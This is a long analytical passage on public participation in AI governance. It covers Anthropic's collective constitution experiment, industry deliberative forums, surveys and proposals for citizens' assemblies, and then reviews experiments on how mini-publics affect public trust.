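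2. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a program for online opinion-mapping. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start them off, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution.
3. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
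4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by how well both groups liked it.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
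6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The score in step 4 is a simple product:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The scoring rule prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose that group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 95% of A and 40% of B support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.38. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, so only the second statement would pass, even though overall support for the two is almost equal.

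It also favours statements that hardly anyone could object to, as the 80% threshold did in Snohomish County. Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed, with votes on the median statement equivalent to a split of about 87% to 13% if nobody passed. That may show a real consensus about chatbots, but most people almost anywhere would agree that an assistant should be friendly and honest. Statements that divided the two groups dropped out, and those raise the questions on which a company most needs to know who should decide.

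Researchers from CIP and Anthropic made all the editorial choices, from the opening statements and deletions to the cut-off and final wording. Several people did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus, and the team published its data so that others could redo the work. Some choices were still debatable. The team deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. Now that AI agents can act on a user's behalf, whether they should report illegal activity is a policy question, and deleting the statement would mean taking a side.

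The cut-off of 95 ideas had no democratic basis either. The team chose it to make the two constitutions similar in length, so that training would probably work and the models would be easy to compare.

Participants read each other's statements but did not talk to each other, hear from experts or receive a briefing on how language models work. The process was closer to a survey whose respondents write some of the questions than to a citizens' assembly. The screening question made this approach easier to defend, but it also excluded people who knew nothing about a technology that would affect them anyway.

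### What the public constitution changed

The researchers found that about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and balanced information, and included a principle that answers should be easy for people with disabilities to use. It also tended to describe good behaviour rather than behaviour to avoid, which was more common in Anthropic's constitution.

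Abiri describes the same figure as 50% divergence. The arithmetic is correct, but an idea that appears on only one list does not necessarily conflict with anything on the other. For example, Anthropic had no specific principle on accessibility, but it seems very unlikely that the company would oppose one.

| Test | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
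| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |

The two ratings come from 500 comparisons for each pair of models, on a scale like chess ratings. A lead of 22 points means people preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in its table, so it is not certain which model people judged less harmful. The bias test covers traits such as age, religion and disability, and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

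On a test of political opinions, both models were closer to liberal Americans than to conservative ones. The model with the public constitution matched every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

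The lower bias scores show that this public constitution did better than the company's on this test. Landemore treats them as evidence that public input can make a model better. But the experiment compared only one public constitution with one company constitution, so it cannot separate the effect of who wrote the principles from the effect of what they contained. A company that copied the line about disabilities without asking anyone might get the same improvement. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

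CIP called the result a success, described the work as "necessarily imperfect" and hoped that companies would build such processes into their main models.

### Did public input reach later versions of Claude?

Anthropic wrote in the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment. This is a small but documented case of a public vote changing the principles behind a commercial model.

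In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a 79-page constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. Landemore writes that a small internal team produced the document, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits a slightly broader group, including many people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. Neither account mentions involving a sample of the public.

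Abiri goes further, arguing that the document incorporates none of the experiment's lessons and that the company's product arm ignored the evidence. This claim is too strong for the years in between, given the disability principle. It is also hard to check for 2026, because many of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's earlier list. But Abiri is right that the new constitution does not mention the experiment. Anthropic also did not repeat the experiment for this document, which has far more influence on users than the 2023 test model had.

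The new format would make a repeat harder, because people can't vote sensibly on 79 pages of connected reasoning one sentence at a time, the way they can vote in a few seconds on "Choose the response that is most friendly". An assembly could instead review a draft over several weekends or judge how the constitution applies to difficult cases. Abiri similarly suggests public bodies that interpret principles through concrete cases.

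Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These talks may well bring in ideas that a team in San Francisco would miss, but they don't show what ordinary members of those groups want, and Anthropic chose whom to invite.

Better consultation would not answer Abiri's main objection. Publishing a constitution makes a company's intentions transparent, but the people who live with the model still cannot remove or overrule the constitution's authors. One could reply that somebody has to decide and that Anthropic at least does so thoughtfully. Abiri accepts that Anthropic is thoughtful but denies that this gives it authority. The same standard also counts against the public constitution, because nobody authorised 1,002 Americans to choose principles for users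 in Kenya or Brazil.

A constitution also covers only part of what a company does. Anthropic says its constitution is for general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over contract terms, and the constitution played no part in it. Even if the public had written the whole constitution, the most dangerous uses would still have depended on a negotiation between a company and a government.

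### Forums with Meta and other companies

Meta has run larger exercises, with more discussion, called Community Forums. These are deliberative polls organised with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in 2022, covered bullying in virtual reality and involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be about what they are and how long companies should keep users' data.

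Landemore gives more than 1,000 participants for each of Meta's two AI forums, while Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, gives 1,500 people from six countries for both together. Siu helps run the Stanford lab, so that figure may be more accurate. Meta's forums used representative samples from each country. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Siu reports that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

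Neither Siu nor Landemore names a product change that Meta made because of these forums. Siu opens the article with an August 2025 Reuters report that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after the reporters asked about it. The company had by then held two forums on how chatbots should behave, but a small group of employees had written these rules in private, and a forum can only influence the questions a company puts to it.

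The Stanford lab then brought several companies together in what it calls the Industry-Wide Forum. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents on the lab's online platform, which uses AI to assist the discussions. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The organisers published the main results in February 2026:

- Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones.
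- They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get approval before completing an action.
- They wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms and not to guess.
- They thought the public needed to understand agents better.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* doesn't give before-and-after percentages for these findings, so readers can't tell whether support for medical agents rose by 3 points or 30. It also mentions no control group, so readers can't tell whether something in the news caused the change. The lab did use control groups in its Colorado poll a month earlier. If the 503 participants were split evenly between the countries, each national result would also have a margin of error of about 6 points.

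Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance, a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's experiment had. One of these reviewers was CIP, which *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes as a partner of the companies in convening the forum. A reviewer with a stake in the event's success is better than none, but a trade union or consumer group that opposed AI agents would have tested the material's balance more rigorously.

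The sponsors would have to do little to follow the findings. Requiring approval before an agent spends money is sensible, but a cautious company would do it anyway to avoid complaints. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. Rob Sherman of Meta said the forum reinforced how companies and researchers can collaborate. Neither mentioned a feature their company would add, drop or delay. The lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

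### What a survey of 52,000 people can tell a company

Companies can reach far more people with surveys that involve no discussion. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for the first of its Public Record surveys, published the following June.

Of these, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. In a discussion, people could explain how they would reconcile the wish for government involvement with the public's low trust in the government to decide.

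The sample of 52,000 is large enough to compare most states, and it includes people who don't use AI. The national margin of error is 0.6 points, compared with about 3 for a sample of 1,000. But a larger sample doesn't show whether respondents would keep an opinion after hearing the arguments against it.

Poll results can depend heavily on how the question is put. Anthropic asked people to pick from a list the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for companies came first, with 47%, and 27% picked slowing AI development. Austin cites a later Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Opinion may have shifted during the year, but people can also support a pause when asked about it directly and still rank three other measures above it. A company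 could choose whichever figure suited its claim about public support for slowing down. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Audrey Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues more generally that polls provide only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals.

The survey falls short of "consult" on IAP2's spectrum because Anthropic didn't promise to report what the answers changed. The company does list policy proposals of its own that it considers relevant to the findings, such as mandatory independent testing and government power to block or recall dangerous systems, but it doesn't say the survey led to them.

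### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that mainly benefits the institution running it. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes it as involvement that extracts something from a community without giving it power. An AI company might extract free advice, training data or good publicity.

A related worry is that company forums could replace laws. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* raised it in 2023, when OpenAI offered money for experiments in public input while governments were still working out how to regulate AI. OpenAI had already said that it saw its efforts "as complements rather than substitutes" for regulation, and Meta said the same about its forum on bullying. OpenAI later funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's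 reach could support.

In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, the political scientists Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr (2024) examine why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned such projects, what remit each company set, how it designed the deliberation and what came of it. These are better questions than whether the executives were sincere, which outsiders can't establish. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee that a project is worth people's time, and a company may have to keep a public promise whatever its motives.

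By that approach, the 2023 experiment looks better than the forums in one respect. The invitation in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and the researchers trained a chatbot on the rules people picked. Once the researchers had edited them, the public's principles were decisive for the test model but only advisory for the product, and participants could easily have missed the difference. Meta and the six companies in the Industry-Wide Forum told people that their views would inform future products, a promise so loose that nobody could show the companies had broken it.

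The organisers concede much of this. Siu writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asks policymakers to create frameworks that encourage companies to use deliberation. Siu argues that the alternative to forums is worse, because a team under pressure to move fast writes the rules and the public finds out from investigative reporters. Companies working alone also miss things that outsiders would notice. Both points are reasonable and justify running forums, but they don't justify describing a forum as shared control.

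A company could meet most of the criticism with little effort. Before the forum, it could name a product decision that is still open, such as whether an agent may make medical appointments without approval. Afterwards, it could publish a reply to each recommendation and a date by which outsiders could check the product. Australia's government did roughly this for its consultation on AI, and an AI company needs permission from fewer people. Until companies do this, outsiders cannot tell whether a forum changed the designers' minds.

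### A global assembly to set the pace

Landemore wants the public to decide larger questions than how a chatbot should behave, including how fast companies should develop AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for governing AI through people chosen by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and is now its cyber ambassador and a research fellow at CIP.

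In September 2026 the leaders of the main American labs said publicly that development might be moving too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that such statements won't end the race, because each lab fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. Labs can also point to China as a reason to reject binding rules at home.

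Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when they expect somebody else to leave first. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead a lab or country gains by racing on.

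Some invented numbers show how this works. The table gives the value of each outcome to one player:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the player thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing down is better when p is above two thirds. The player needs confidence in the rival but doesn't need a world government to force anyone to slow down. However, a stag hunt requires everybody to cooperate. If each of eight rivals independently has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them do is only 66%, just under the two thirds needed.

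Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The evaluators could provide verification, but the labs bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

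The argument depends on the table's value of 3 for racing while the rival slows down. If that were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Trustworthy information doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who knows the rival will slow down still does better by racing. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects its lead to be lasting and safe would disagree, and an assembly would have to change that government's mind before trustworthy information about the rival could help.

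Members of an assembly also can't see inside a data centre, so they would depend on the same evaluators for their facts. They could add thresholds that no lab had written and judge publicly whether a lab had kept to them. For Beijing and Washington to believe that judgement, the organisers would have to recruit members in both countries, and those members would have to be free to say that their own side had cheated.

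### A faster version, through the chatbots

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a quicker plan on the assumption that there may not be time for a global assembly. It has three tiers, and each can correct the one before:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months, with regional differences left visible.
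2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries and towns hold assemblies, and referendums where possible. A final global assembly ratifies, changes or replaces the draft.

In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels considers Engaged California a working example of the second tier. It is a platform where the state's residents discuss how AI affects work and society. The state government runs it and can act on what residents say, an advantage that a global version would lack.

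Anthropic has tried something close to the first tier. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. This shows that companies can collect answers at this scale, but not that the answers represent humanity. Every respondent was a customer of one company, and even a billion chatbot users would leave out most of the world's eight billion people. Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men and that later generations corrected them. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect draft, though it gives the people left out no particular reason to accept that draft in the meantime.

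The companies' models would also summarise what the public thinks about those companies. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found that the answers of 25 frontier models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in 88 countries, and covered a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. Using several models could expose some disagreements, but a few labs would still control them all. An independent group would need to read a random sample of the public's original answers and write its own summary for comparison.

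### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Other campaigners want citizens to have a place in talks that governments already hold. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, has set out five options for global public deliberation on AI:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of local dialogues around the world
- a process that uses technology to gather many people's views
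- adding questions about AI to deliberations that are already planned.

The options differ mainly in how much they depend on new institutions. A review panel needs only a summit with a report to review, and its members would have something specific to respond to. An independent assembly can choose its own question, but no one is obliged to consider its conclusions.

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign combines several of these. It aims to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and about 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. At the end of that month it published recommendations for how the next dialogue could support a citizens' track. In September it held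 workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

So campaigners were still asking the UN to adopt the citizens' track. António Guterres is also about to leave office as Secretary-General, at what *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes as a critical moment for AI governance. A successor could give citizens a formal slot in the dialogue at little expense, though delegates could still ignore what they heard there.

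### Mandate, enforcement, speed and money

A company can immediately give a citizens' assembly authority over the company's own AI model, and the UN can listen to an assembly's views. Authority over how fast every lab develops AI is much harder to obtain, because the governments that could grant it, above all those of the US and China, are among those the assembly is supposed to restrain.

Even a fair lottery would produce an assembly that some powerful countries disliked. If organisers divided 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States 4. American politicians would probably object that four Americans had almost no influence over American companies. If organisers gave extra seats to countries with frontier labs, everyone else could object that the assembly represented the industry's hosts. Trust also varies by region, which a single worldwide answer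 to "who should decide?" would hide. CIP's surveys found that trust in AI companies was relatively high in Asia, at 31.9%, and went with lower trust in governments, while Europe showed the reverse.

Landemore acknowledges that a global AI constitution would bind states only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners and governments could cite it, and violators' reputations would suffer over the years. The plan would also penalize countries that refuse to take part, such as by excluding them from joint safety research and from preferential deals on computing power and chips. This would put more pressure on a country that has to buy its chips abroad than on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. A norm that takes decades to develop is also poorly suited to a race that Landemore expects to be decided in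 a few years.

Abiri would place the authority in public institutions, for example through laws that require companies to train frontier models on principles written by the public. A government could enforce a national law of this kind with the usual inspections and fines. The law would cover only companies within that country's reach, so it would have to start without a worldwide public taking part.

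A citizens' assembly could hardly judge each new AI model before its release. Snohomish County needed eleven months from the council's approval to the final vote on a single question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the more realistic option of having an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review their conduct afterwards. For frontier AI, members could decide what evidence of danger should stop a training run, and leave evaluators to judge when a lab had reached that point. Members would have to meet again regularly, since a threshold written for this year's models could be irrelevant to next year's.

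Landemore asks technology companies to fund the early tiers, and governments and the UN to provide public money and official standing for the assemblies. The August plan has no budget. Companies could start soonest because they have the money and already own the channels to users, but they would be paying for a process that might recommend slowing them down. Five foundations paid for Snohomish County's assembly, which kept vendors from being its main funders, but a permanent global institution would need a steadier income. A compulsory levy on frontier labs, fixed for several years and paid into a fund they don't control, would probably be safer than donations, because a company that dislikes one assembly's result can decline to fund the next.

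## Does participation build trust?

Institutions often involve the public because they want people to trust them more. The Dutch government named trust among the goals of its algorithm register, and Landemore and Tang want a global assembly that rival powers would believe when they don't believe each other. In the case of the county's emergency-call software, "trust" could mean any of four things:

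- Participants' trust in the process: the jurors who studied the software think that the organisers ran the jury fairly.
- The wider public's trust in the process: residents who only read about the jury think so too.
- Trust in government: residents expect the county to make good decisions, about software or in general.
- Trust in the technology: callers and operators expect the software to recognise a cardiac arrest.

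Participation can raise one kind of trust and lower another. For example, a member of a citizens' jury may come to trust the jury more and the software it examined less. Most experiments measure trust in the decision process, often through perceived legitimacy, which combines fairness and acceptance. Some measure trust in government, but hardly any measure trust in a technology.

### From the participants to everyone else

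People who take part tend to like the experience, as Minozzi and colleagues found in their experiment on immigration policy. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites earlier studies in which participants felt that others took their views seriously and then trusted politics more.

However, those participants had all agreed to come, so the studies can't show how people who have given up on government would have reacted. The groups are also tiny. Snohomish County's assembly had 29 members at the end, or one for every 30,000 residents. Even if all of them now trust the county government completely, overall trust among residents will barely change unless the effect spreads to people who only heard about the assembly.

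Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, give two reasons why trust might spread beyond a mini-public's members. Outsiders may see the members as people like themselves who speak on their behalf. They may also take the money and effort spent on a mini-public as a sign that the government cares what citizens think.

### A biased panel and the people who lost

Ireland is a good place to test this because its citizens' assemblies on abortion and other subjects have made the format familiar. In November and December 2022, 1,308 adults living there took part in an online experiment about an imaginary decision on a universal basic income. The proposal would give every adult €200 a week, plus €30 for each dependent child. The payment would replace most other benefits and be funded by higher taxes.

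Participants first said whether they supported the plan, and about half did. Each participant then read that parliament had decided against what they wanted. People who get their way tend to call almost any procedure fair, so it is more informative to ask those who don't.

Participants each read one of six randomly assigned versions of how the decision was made. In one, parliament decided alone. In the other five, parliament followed a mini-public's recommendation, which also went against the reader. These five differed only in who sat on the mini-public.

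| Who sat on the mini-public | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No mini-public | Baseline | Baseline |
| A close match to the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| 20 points too many graduates | Smaller gain, not clearly different from the row above | Same |
| 5 points too many people from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
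| 20 points too many people from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The scale seems to run from 0 to 1, so 0.17 would be 1.7 points on a 10-point scale. The difference is about 60% of a standard deviation, which is a lot for a few lines of text. "The other side" means people who disagreed with the reader, so supporters of the basic income read that the panel had too many opponents, and opponents read that it had too many supporters.

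A 5-point bias, or two people on a panel of 40, cut the gains by about half or more. Even if the population were evenly split and everyone accepted the invitation, a fair draw would be off by two or more members about 64% of the time. An organiser who ran a fair draw and published the exact figures would therefore often have to report a bias at least this large.

A 20-point bias in opinions removed the gain. Chance alone would produce a bias that large in only about 2 out of 100 draws, but the way people are recruited can produce one nearly as large. In the earlier example of an assembly on AI, worried people were overrepresented by 17 points.

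Graduates did not react noticeably better than other people to a panel with too many graduates. This suggests that people care about balance itself, not just about having more people like themselves on the panel.

Readers in the experiment learned exactly how skewed the panel was, which rarely happens outside an experiment. Ireland's own assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and well-educated members, and the Irish media hardly discussed it. Bias probably reduces public support for a real assembly only when somebody publicises it, and the people most likely to do so are those who dislike the recommendations.

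### Does the public care how a jury is designed?

An experiment in Finland points the other way. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, asked people about a real citizens' jury, in which 33 Finns met online for three days in April 2021 to comment on 14 climate measures proposed by the environment ministry. That June, 2,992 people answered a survey. Apart from a small group who got no information about the jury, each read one of 16 descriptions of it. All the descriptions were true, but each included or left out four facts:

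- University researchers had organised the jury for the ministry.
- The members represented the population as well as possible in age, gender, education and place of residence.
- They had read balanced material and questioned seven experts.
- They had made a particular recommendation, which the description quoted with the jury's reasons.

Readers then rated the jury on six questions, such as whether citizens' juries are a trustworthy way to plan climate policy. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score measures trust in the jury itself, whereas the Irish experiment measured reactions to a decision.

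Only the recommendation changed the score. People who read it gave the jury about 5.6 on average, and people who didn't gave it 5.2. The effect is real but small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The paper calls it a very large effect that accounts for over half of the variation in trust, but in its own results table the whole statistical model, including all four facts, explains only about 1.3%.

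The effect on trust may also depend on which recommendation people read. Few shoppers would object to the excerpt, which supported cheaper climate-friendly food and opposed artificially raising the price of any other food. The jury had criticised some of the ministry's other proposals, and an excerpt about a costly or divisive measure could have had a different effect. Trust rose among people who were sceptical of ambitious climate policy, though the researchers found no clear difference between them and everyone else.

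The design facts had almost no effect. Information about how the members were chosen raised agreement with two of the six statements, that a jury can represent diverse views and that it will influence political decisions. Three design facts and six statements make 18 possible effects, so about one would appear by chance.

The Irish and Finnish results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the experiments made different comparisons. Finnish readers saw either "33 citizens" or a longer phrase saying that the 33 represented the whole population. Neither version described the jury as skewed. If people already assume that a jury is reasonably balanced, confirming it adds little trust, while learning that it is biased could greatly reduce trust. Himmelroos and colleagues had instead expected people to assume that the members were volunteers unless told otherwise.

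Irish readers had also just lost, and a panel full of their opponents gave them a good reason to reject the result. The Finns were judging a jury that had only given advice. The Irish were also better prepared to notice the design, because most had heard of mini-publics and the experiment began by explaining that a decision can be made in different ways, whereas Finnish authorities had organised only two national mini-publics before this one.

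A third experiment helps to choose between these explanations. Luxembourg's government held a climate assembly in 2022, and researchers told each of six groups of residents one true fact about its members. On some points, the members differed a lot from the population. For example, 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population, and 43% found politics very interesting, compared with 24%. Yet none of the six facts clearly changed how willing people were overall to accept such an assembly's recommendations. So exact figures alone aren't enough to damage support for an assembly. The members had not yet made any recommendations, so nobody had lost anything. This suggests that losing was an important part of the Irish result.

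Some groups in Luxembourg did react to information about the assembly's membership. Among people who had been sceptical or undecided about the assembly, acceptance rose from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10 when they learned that its share of Luxembourg nationals matched the population's. Among people who had favoured it, acceptance fell when they learned that it had too few less-educated members, too many government supporters or too many people who put the environment ahead of jobs. These results come from many subgroup comparisons, so they are hints at most.

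Himmelroos and colleagues cite other studies in which good design did not improve people's opinions of the participating group. In one, people considered a randomly selected group no more legitimate than a group of volunteers. In an American study, voters thought less of a citizens' panel after learning that it had heard from advocates for and against the proposal. That is awkward for organisers, because hearing from both sides is one of the main safeguards against a biased learning phase. Perhaps the voters took "advocates" to mean lobbyists.

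People may also trust the same assembly for different reasons. When an assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system, people with populist attitudes trusted the assembly more if they thought its members were like them. Others trusted it more if they thought the members had become experts. An organiser who tells the public only that the members are ordinary residents, or only how much they learned, will probably persuade only one of these groups.

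### What people learn from the news

Most people never read a jury's report, but they may see a news story about it. In *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments*, Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2025) compared the two in Lapland, Finland's northernmost region. A jury of 33 residents had met there over two weekends in November 2022 and written ten recommendations on forests and climate change.

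The following spring, the researchers surveyed people in the region and analysed 851 responses. Of the respondents, 262 had read the jury's full statement, 252 had read a story about it by the public broadcaster Yle, and 337 had read neither. Yle's headline was about the jury's wish to limit the felling of young forests. The story covered only a few of the ten recommendations and mentioned that forestry professionals had criticised the law on the same grounds.

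The survey asked whether forest decisions were fair, whether officials based them on current information, and how well Lapland looked after its forests. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, people who had read neither text scored 0.56, readers of the full statement 0.55 and readers of the news story 0.49. The news story lowered scores by about a third of a standard deviation.

The drop was in the perceived legitimacy of forest policy, not of the jury. This is closest to a loss of trust in government. Readers may still have trusted the jury a good deal, since someone who believes a jury's criticism of a policy should think less of the policy.

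But the story also misled some readers. About 20% of those who read it were certain of the false claim that young, undergrown forests are the best carbon stores, compared with 10% of those who had read nothing. The story's readers may have guessed this from the headline. Readers of the full statement learned a little, answering 43% of nine factual questions correctly, compared with 38% for the others.

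The experiment can't separate the effect of the broadcaster from the effect of the story's content. The jury's own short summary, with the same few recommendations and no background, might have had the same effect. Leino and colleagues suggest that juries write clearer summaries and that organisers involve journalists earlier. A jury on the emergency-call software might report that the tool catches most cardiac arrests but misses more when callers have strong accents. If its summary doesn't include both points, a reporter in a hurry may use only the second.

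### When the government ignores the advice

Asking people for their views and then ignoring them may be worse than not asking. Van Dijk and Lefevere describe a laboratory game by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse in which one player kept $17 of $20 and gave the other $3. Recipients who could speak before the split rated the divider as less fair, and were less satisfied, than those who could not, although both groups got the same $3.

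Germann and colleagues tested whether the same happens with mini-publics. Between December 2020 and January 2021, they gave 1,309 Irish citizens a scenario about a basic income, in which everyone again ended up on the losing side. Some read that no assembly had taken part, some that the final decision followed an assembly's advice, and some that it went against that advice. For half of each group parliament took the final decision, and for the other half voters took it in a referendum. These are the average ratings out of 10, calculated from the paper's regression results:

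| Role of the assembly | Who decided | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parliament | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Advice overruled | Parliament | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Advice followed | Parliament | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| None | Referendum | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Advice overruled | Referendum | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Advice followed | Referendum | 6.9 | 7.1 |

When parliament followed the assembly, perceived fairness rose by 1.2 points and acceptance by 0.8. When parliament overruled it, both gains were small enough to be due to chance. Across decisions by parliament and by referendum, an overruled assembly still raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points, about half as much as one whose advice was followed, but did not clearly raise acceptance. Even when the assembly was overruled, neither rating fell below its level without one.

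The two groups also differed in whether the assembly had agreed with the reader. Everyone had to lose, so the assembly had agreed with the reader only when parliament overruled it. The experiment therefore shows how people react when politicians reject advice they agreed with, but not advice they disliked, since anyone who disliked the rejected advice would have won.

Nearly all of the effect came from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 out of 10 or lower. An assembly made no difference to people with more trust, whether or not parliament followed its recommendations. That is encouraging for governments that want to reach distrustful citizens, but it also means those citizens notice when parliament ignores the assembly.

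The referendum had a larger effect than any assembly. It raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance ratings by 1.2, and people on the losing side gave similar ratings whether voters had confirmed or rejected the assembly's advice. As Arnstein might have expected, people value a vote of their own more than advice from a few dozen strangers. But a county can't hold a referendum on every piece of software it buys.

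Van Dijk and Lefevere got a harsher result in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In June and July 2020, 3,102 people read fictional newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, the government had gathered a mini-public of 50 randomly selected citizens, who recommended two measures out of eight. The article said their advice was not binding. The government then adopted both measures, one of them or neither. In other versions, it decided without a mini-public. The table shows differences, on scales from 1 to 7, from the version in which the government discussed the matter internally and decided.

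| Measure | Both recommendations adopted | Neither adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the Flemish government | No clear change | −0.24 |
| Trust in it to take good transport decisions | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |

The first row shows that following the panel's advice did not clearly raise general trust in government, but ignoring it lowered that trust. A government that holds a mini-public mainly to become more popular therefore risks losing trust and is unlikely to gain much.

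Adopting one recommendation out of two also left people less satisfied than if there had been no panel, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere had made no prediction about this case and advise caution. But governments usually adopt only some of a mini-public's recommendations, as Jared Mead expected Snohomish County's council to do. Adopting 30 recommendations out of 35 would probably look better than adopting one out of two.

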